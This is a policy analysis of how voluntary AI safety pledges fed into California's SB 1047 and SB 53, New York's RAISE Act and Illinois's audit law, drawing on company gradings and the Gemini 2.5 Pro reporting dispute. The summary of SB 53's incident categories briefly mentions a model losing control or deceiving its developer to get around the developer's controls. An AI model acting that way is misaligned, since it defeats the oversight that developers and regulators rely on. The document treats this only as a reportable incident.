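A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each point would score 54 per cent, which may be the most useful figure for a legislator. Together, the frameworks therefore offered much more to copy than any single one did, particularly on internal governance, where the combined score would be 75 per cent.

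SaferAI graded what companies wrote, not what they did, so its assessment has the opposite limitation to the White House study's. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them.

There is some evidence that companies acted on their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If-then commitments were designed to work this way, and no American law required the safeguards. But the companies still released those models, so these cases don't test the promise to hold one back. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 came closer to testing that promise.

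### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented complaint about a broken Seoul promise concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, saying the model beat rivals "by meaningful margins". Within days it had made the model available to all its free users. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, pointed to the reporting promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Its head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental".

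Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations. It reported that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but had not yet reached a dangerous level, and it mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter that called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and a breach of trust. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to do three things:

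- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- publish safety reports on a set timetable
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so

Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models. It also named the other outside testers to TIME, including Apollo Research. But it said the UK institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

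PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, cites two of the Seoul paragraphs in its briefing *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The weaker half of its complaint concerns the paragraph that requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done this, and PauseAI accuses it only of violating the spirit of the paragraph by reporting late. The Seoul text sets no date for a report and doesn't require a government to test a model before release.

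The other paragraph is about explaining the role of governments and other outsiders. Google had left direct questions about the British institute unanswered in April, and its later reports didn't settle them. It gave a clear answer only five months after the release, once the parliamentarians had complained. Even here Google could argue that the promise had no deadline, but such a late explanation is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

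Other developers also relied on loose definitions. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and published its report on the Deep Research tool 22 days late. Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's first one. The companies did not renounce their promises, but they disputed or left open which products the promises covered and when they had to fulfill them. A statute can settle both questions by defining the covered products and setting a deadline.

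Some observers drew that conclusion at once. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept stumbling, lawmakers would have to impose clear transparency requirements. PauseAI's British director said it was time for "real regulation". So in this case the pledge gave campaigners a standard to hold Google to and didn't quiet the demand for a law, contrary to the forestalling view. But their demand did not produce a British law. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the release, had said in the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests, but by early 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

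### Grades since the first laws took effect

Later gradings no longer measure voluntary conduct alone, because they cover a period when companies were preparing for legal duties or already had them. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

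| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises, end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall safety, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
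| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | did not sign | no framework | D- |
| Mistral | did not sign | no framework | F |

The columns measure different things, and only the first is a direct test of a pledge. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three.

The index's most important finding for the ratchet hypothesis is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned the hardest promise at the centre of their frameworks, which was to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. During the same period, these four companies and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

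Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute behind the grades has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the expert graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, which leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. That may explain Mistral's low grade, but it doesn't explain why the framework Mistral promised in Seoul is missing.

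Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found a decline. It scores developers on 100 indicators of openness about their models, from training data to effects on society, and the average fell by 17 points in a year, to 41 out of 100. The researchers had made several indicators more demanding, which accounts for some of the fall, but not for the drop in the share of companies willing to submit a report, from 74 to 30 per cent. IBM came first with 95 points despite having no Seoul framework, so a company can be very open about its models without promising to limit them.

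### Whether the pledges changed anything

A company can keep a promise by carrying on as before, and there are signs of this in the White House results. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent, although both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. Four signatories founded the forum in the same month as the pledge, which had called for such a body, so its creation may be one change the pledge did cause.

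The Seoul commitments provide better evidence of an effect. Thirteen of the original sixteen companies had no framework when they signed, and seven of them had one by March 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had published none by the time of SaferAI's assessment. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, since METR's list grew from three companies to twelve around that date and then stopped growing. But the companies that signed may already have been the most willing to write a framework. The EU had also adopted its AI Act by then, and the large developers knew that similar duties were coming. The pledge probably brought some frameworks forward, but the record can't show how many would never have existed without it.

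Without a law, companies were most likely to keep promises that helped sell their products or that they could satisfy by publishing a document. They were much less likely to show outsiders their test results. The leading developers also loosened their promise to halt development, and none of them had publicly halted a model under it before then. Legislators who wanted to require safety frameworks could copy the practice of the ten original signatories that had published one and criticize the six that had not. California's legislature later gave uneven reporting as a reason for SB 53. Legislators had almost no examples of pausing to copy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

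## California: making companies' own safety documents enforceable

California's first attempt to turn the pledges into law failed, and the second succeeded but required much less. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the first bill in September 2023, two months after the White House signing, and introduced it as SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train.

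### SB 1047 and the promises behind it

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety plan before training a covered model and, before releasing it, to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes these provisions in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its July analysis of the bill that followed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled and to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats.

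In the summer of 2024, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that the large labs had already publicly committed to the bill's core requirement, safety testing. He wanted to make the White House commitments "a matter of law" because a company might abandon a voluntary promise under new leadership or competitive pressure.

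He was right about the testing, since red-teaming was one of the eight White House commitments. The ban on release also had a precedent in Seoul, where companies had agreed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. But each company judged its own models under the Seoul pledge, while SB 1047 would have let the state challenge that judgement in court. Neither pledge included compulsory audits, a shutdown capability or liability for a catastrophe.

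Three companies that had signed both pledges objected. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August. It argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It listed the voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from OpenAI and others among the federal efforts already under way.

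That letter is direct evidence for the forestalling view, because a signatory cited the pledge in arguing against a law that would have enforced it. OpenAI's main objection, though, was that a state would be doing the regulating, and the company said it supported federal regulation. Wiener doubted that Congress would act. In his reply, quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he repeated that the bill asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing".

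On the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Legislators had already adopted many of the amendments Anthropic had requested. They had dropped a proposed state division that would have issued detailed guidance, and had sharply limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred.

In the letter, Anthropic identified two gaps in the voluntary system. Some companies still had no safety plan or only a vague one, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. SB 53 later addressed both. But Anthropic warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted a harder incentive, such as stronger liability for catastrophes, but SB 53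 did not include one.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

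Newsom supported some form of regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Governor Newsom's veto is the strongest early evidence that voluntary commitments do not automatically lead to binding law. The leading American developers had signed pledges, several had published frameworks, and the bill's author had cited their promises in its favour, but the bill still failed after the legislature passed it. The veto is much weaker evidence that the pledges forestalled a law, because Newsom did not mention them. The government work he cited was guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and risk analyses by California's own agencies.

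Wiener said in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### The case for transparency

Newsom had asked three academics to help the state find a workable approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. It argued in detail for requiring companies to disclose what they know, though it took no position on any bill.

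Part of that case is historical. The group argued that the firm making a product often knows the most about its risks and may have reasons to keep quiet. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was dangerous, while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on the danger. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Energy companies modelled global warming accurately but told the public that the science was uncertain. The group did not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

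The group also had data on how little AI developers disclosed. In the 2024 edition of Stanford's transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society. The White House and Seoul commitments both encouraged public reporting, but the group judged that existing measures, including these pledges, left important gaps. It expected a reporting duty to be fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information internally.

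A disclosure law also has a better chance of surviving in court than some alternatives. The US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, but according to the report, judges are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable.

The report considered publication insufficient and also recommended outside evaluation to check companies' claims, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. It noted that a whistleblower law covering only illegal acts may not protect an employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy, because breaching a voluntary policy is not necessarily illegal.

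Newsom had asked for evidence, and much of what the group found came from documents that companies had published voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. These disclosures fit Paul Christiano's 2023 prediction that voluntary policies would produce information that could justify a rule.

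### How SB 53 grew and shrank

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. On 9 July he announced amendments that expanded the bill and drew on the report's recommendations, according to Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored it. He later gave legislators the same account, describing the veto, the governor's working group and the decision to incorporate parts of its report (hearing transcript published by CalMatters).

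The Assembly privacy committee then strengthened the bill in mid-July. Its amendments required developers to set capability thresholds and to disclose when a model exceeded them. From 2030, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether each large developer was following its own safety plan. The committee chose the late date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

Legislators dropped the audit requirement over the summer. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it first among the provisions cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' risk assessments for internally used models confidential.

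| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has this | No provision |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Main size test, besides computing power | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $100 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties |

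Two changes, however, made the bill stricter. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the final text lowered the first figure to 50. The July text also required developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety plan, and the final text added "comply with". This addition leaves little doubt that a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own plan.

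Anthropic endorsed the bill and, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, noted that the requirements largely matched what it already did. It therefore had little to lose from the law, while rivals with weaker practices would have to catch up. Wiener's office made the same commercial argument, saying the bill would "establish a level playing field".

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had done both. The proposal would have meant that one voluntary agreement could satisfy a binding state law. Legislators adopted only a narrow version, which allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reporting.

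The state senate gave SB 53 its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose the bill but stressed that federal law needed to override state rules. Meta, which had criticised SB 1047, called the new law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Several business groups, including the Chamber of Progress, remained opposed.

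Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his signing statement presented it as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal framework in place. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025), although some secondary accounts give another date.

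### What a developer has to do

Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law. It also states that no existing model has crossed the compute threshold, but Grok-3 already had. The full text, in AGORA's archive, sets out the duties of a large developer in this order:

1. **Write and publish a framework.** The company describes on its website how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally.
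2. **Follow the framework.** The company must implement and comply with what it has written.
3. **Report on each new model.** Before or at the time of release, the company publishes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A substantially modified model needs a report too.
4. **Report internal risks.** Normally every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.
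5. **Report critical incidents.** The company has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law recognises four kinds of critical incident. Two are loss of control over a model and theft or alteration of model weights, but only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from one of the catastrophic risks the law defines. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

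Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but they do not need a framework. The law's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller ones that breach these duties face no fine under it.

No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds don't violate these rules. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the omissions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

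The law also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks. Companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or any violation of the act, to the attorney general or federal authorities. A breach of the company's framework is now a violation, so the protection covers employees who report one. This closes the gap that the governor's working group had found.

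These rules would have settled much of the argument over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, if that model was above the compute threshold. Under SB 53, the report is due by the day a company makes the model available to others. The law makes an exception for releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but Google would have struggled to use it for such a widely available product. Whether GPT-4.1 needed a report would likewise depend on how many operations were used to train it, not on how OpenAI described it.

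### From promise to penalty

A requirement in Anthropic's safety policy shows how the law changes a company's position. *The California Report* quotes the policy as of February 2025, when it required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

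In 2025 Anthropic's commitment to use these safeguards was voluntary. That February it reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need them, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary. If it had released the model without them, California could not have fined it for ignoring its own policy.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Suppose that another large developer had the same sentence in its published framework when SB 53 took effect, and that its tests later show that a new model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The sentence now requires the stricter safeguards. But they would take two months to build and a competitor is about to launch, so the company releases the model without them.

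The company has broken the law at that moment, even if nobody ever misuses the model. It must also publish a report by the day of release. An honest report would contain evidence against the company, and a report without the test results would violate the duty to report. The company instead states that it followed its framework. This is a second violation, because the company knows the statement is false.

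An employee on the testing team tells the attorney general, the only person who can bring a case. The fine depends on how serious the violations were, with a maximum of $1 million for each, so the company faces up to $2 million for breaking its framework and lying about it. That is 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and trivial for the largest developers. If the early launch is worth $50 million in sales, the fine will not change the decision. The company might worry more about a public trial over whether it had lied about a biological weapons test.

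Its lawyers could also argue that the model's help was not "significant", or that the people in the test had more than a "basic" technical background. A court would then have to decide what the company had meant by those words. More precise wording would make the attorney general's case easier, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

### Who decides what the framework contains

A company can also avoid an enforcement case by first changing the commitment it would otherwise break. SB 53 requires each large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law doesn't set a standard for the justification or prohibit weaker safeguards. The text also leaves unclear whether a company may rely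 on a revision it hasn't yet published. The Seoul commitments already allowed companies to change their approach if they explained why, and SB 53 adds a deadline.

The first version leaves companies almost as much freedom. According to the privacy committee's analyses, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company must explain how it sets thresholds but may set them very high, and it must describe its approach to outside evaluation but need not hire an evaluator. The low grades that Stelling and colleagues gave the existing frameworks show how little a company might bind itself to.

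The company can still weaken its framework, but it can't do so in secret, lie about its reasons, or leave out a subject on the list.

A related arrangement is enforced self-regulation, which John Braithwaite proposed in the early 1980s and developed with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes its own rules, since it knows its business better than the government and can update them faster than a legislature. A regulator reviews the rules and sends them back if they are too weak. The company employs its own inspectors, and the regulator checks that they are tough and independent. The state can punish the company for breaking the rules it wrote.

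SB 53 has the first and last parts of this design. It has no regulator who can reject weak rules, and legislators removed the audit, which was its nearest equivalent to the inspection. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on those middle parts to stop companies from writing rules for their own convenience.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving standards for the frameworks out of the law at first. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic wrote that methods for reducing AI risk were still changing quickly and that companies were better placed than most others to find out which ones worked. It suggested that a law could require a safety process without dictating its contents, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practice was clearer. On that timetable, California should be ready to consider firmer standards by about 2027. The act asks the state's technology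 department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not whether to set standards for the frameworks.

### SB 53 against the four tests

SB 53's main duties match what companies had already promised, since it requires both the frameworks promised in Seoul and the model reports promised at the White House. It does not require companies to keep the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to hold back a model whose risks they cannot control. California can enforce that promise only if a company includes it in its framework and keeps it there.

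The evidence that voluntary commitments led to the act is unusually direct. The legislature declares in the act's findings that the major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". It adds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and concludes that reporting must be mandatory. These findings match the feasibility and uneven compliance steps of the ratchet. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release, Wiener's office named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary commitments and said that SB 53 "codifies" those commitments.

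A sponsor has an obvious reason to present a bill as something companies have already accepted, and the findings cite the practice of publishing frameworks without mentioning the White House or Seoul. A common cause also explains part of the link between the frameworks and the law. Wiener published his first outline the same month the first framework appeared, so he probably would have proposed some AI safety law without the frameworks. But they clearly influenced which law he could pass. SB 1047 went well beyond what companies had promised and failed, while SB 53 stayed close to existing practice and became law. The pledges may have made a modest law easier to enact and a stricter one harder to justify, which would mean that the ratchet and forestalling both occurred.

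California's attorney general can sue and a court can impose a penalty, which neither pledge allowed. But the fines are small for companies of this size. The state has no outside auditor to find violations and depends heavily on whistleblowers and companies' own reports. The enforcement record since January 2026 would show how California has used these powers.

It is too early to tell whether the act's requirements will last. The act has been in force for less than a year, and it states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Federal politicians have tried to pass such a preemption. A company can also weaken its own duties without any change to the statute, by rewriting the framework that defines them.

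## New York and Illinois: how later states copied and extended the California law

New York and Illinois both copied most of SB 53 within a year of its signing, and each added something to it. Once one state has a rule for frontier developers, it is politically easier for a second state to adopt it, because the wording already exists and one governor has accepted it. Companies sell the same models in every state, so a developer that complies in California spends little more if New York requires the same thing, and it will usually prefer identical wording to new definitions. But the existing law also makes it harder for a later state to go further, because opponents can present it as the reasonable standard.

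### The New York bill and the companies' promises

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, referred to companies' existing promises. Gounardes (2025) pointed out in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that many major companies had "voluntarily committed to create safety plans" but that no law required them to.

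Bores was harsher in an opinion article that autumn, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. He wrote that the companies had "failed to meet voluntary commitments" and were undercutting one another on safety. He gave the example of a company that spends six months testing a model while its rival spends three and launches first. The slower company loses customers, so it cuts its next round of tests to three months. His remedy drew on New York's cybersecurity law, which already requires companies that hold residents' data to maintain reasonable security and report breaches, and lets the attorney general sue those that don't.

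The sponsors also pointed to a newer pledge, the EU's voluntary code of practice. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), they argued that the signatures of Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others showed that their own bill was feasible. They cited promises that companies had broken as evidence that a law was necessary.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2025), a blogger's close reading of the bill, found that most affected developers already did what it required and would mainly have to add the tests they planned to run. Mowshowitz reports that the bill passed the Assembly 119 to 22 and the Senate 58 to 1.

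### Lobbying and the governor's rewrite

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had circulated a memo against the bill before the vote, according to Mowshowitz. The campaign then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until late December to sign or veto the bill. Two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, had already lobbied legislators without success, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). One campaign group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one. Google and Meta had promised in Seoul to publish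 the kind of safety plan the bill required.

Even Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, had reservations. Its co-founder Jack Clark called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear" (quoted in the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight*).

In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* both reported this from people who had seen the document. One of them told Lapowsky that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. Another saw little difference between the proposal and a veto. The large developers already had these duties in California, so the main effect would be to let New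 York's attorney general enforce them too.

A super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had just launched an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the fund. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the attack had frightened Governor Hochul. But Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Her spokesperson said that donations did not affect government decisions. Hochul's own explanation, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

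New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes in its next session. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms on 19 December 2025 and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What New York lost and what it kept

Legislators had already cut the bill before it reached Governor Hochul. An earlier version, on the New York State Senate's website, required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers, even if the danger they reported broke no law. Neither provision was in the bill that passed in June, which is available as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). CSIS attributes the loss of the audit to fierce opposition. Hochul's main deletion was the ban on releasing dangerous models. The last column of the table follows the final text, also published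 by the New York State Senate.

| | Earlier version | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | None |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Main size test for a company | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
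| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The new size test lets a company with little revenue avoid most of the duties, however much it spends on training. The June bill also covered expensive models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The bill's supporters had wanted to cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek this way, but the final text doesn't mention distillation.

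New York's act has none of California's special whistleblower protections for safety staff. The statute confirms CSIS's account on this point, but METR's summary of the state laws, updated in July 2026, implies otherwise. It lists New York's duties as the same as California's apart from a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. New York's general labour law does protect employees who report violations of law, and a breach of a company's published framework will become such a violation in January.

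City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how the sponsors won back several points in the last days of bargaining. In New York, a company must explain "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California requires it to explain only how it "approaches" them. It must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, compared with California's 15 days from discovery. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

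However, the 72-hour deadline now applies to fewer events. The June bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. The final text, like California's law, covers theft only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a developer's most dangerous model, this provision would not require the developer to tell New York until someone was hurt. The only near miss that the final text covers is dangerous deception by a model, as in California.

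New York's most substantial addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers. These developers must file a statement with the office naming their major owners, and they face a fine of $1,000 a day if they operate without one on file. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly report on incidents and recommend changes to the law. It can also make rules, including ones that require companies to disclose more, without another vote in the legislature. It has no express power to reject a company's framework as too weak.

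The earlier example of a company that breaks its own framework and then lies about it shows the cut in fines. The company faces up to $2 million in California. In New York it would face up to $4 million if a court treated the lie as a later violation, and under the June bill it would have faced $40 million. That bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop, a remedy missing from the final text.

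Tech:NYC, the local industry association, welcomed the outcome. Its statement, Tech:NYC (2025), called alignment with California a positive step toward reducing "patchwork policy".

### The audit in Illinois

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported in June that Governor JB Pritzker was expected to sign it soon, and by late July METR was listing it among the laws that govern frontier developers. The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and requires the same kind of framework and model reports. CSIS gives the act's normal deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but METR, citing the relevant section, gives 72 hours.

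Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. METR describes how the audit will work:

1. Every year the developer hires an independent auditor who is competent in the safety of frontier models. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
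2. The developer hands over all the material the auditor reasonably needs. It may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement.
3. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and whether it published the required model reports.
4. The auditor's report states whether the developer has substantially complied. It explains any material departures, recommends corrections and assesses the developer's internal controls.
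5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which may ask to see more.

This audit covers procedure, and the act does not tell the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. By contrast, under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, licensed reviewers would assess whether a framework is adequate.

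Even so, the audit would matter for the company in the earlier example, which released a model without the safeguards its framework required. In California, the attorney general might never learn of the violation unless an employee came forward. In Illinois, an auditor could compare the framework with the test results and would have to report the mismatch, though perhaps not until months after the release. But if the company had deleted the requirement and published the revised framework before the release, the auditor could truthfully report that it had complied.

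Illinois also gives whistleblowers somewhat more protection than California does. Its general whistleblower law will now cover anyone who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. METR notes that this provision doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

CSIS records that Illinois legislators kept the audit duty but does not explain why they succeeded where California and New York had failed. The duty's narrow scope and late start can't fully explain it, because the audit California dropped in 2025 was also a check on whether companies followed their own plans, and it would have started in 2030, two years later than Illinois's. The timing of the Illinois bill may have mattered more. By 2026 the largest developers already had to publish and follow frameworks in California, so Illinois was adding a check on an existing duty instead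 of creating both at once. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model had also renewed political concern about dangerous capabilities. Either could have helped, but there is no direct evidence that legislators voted for the audit because of them.

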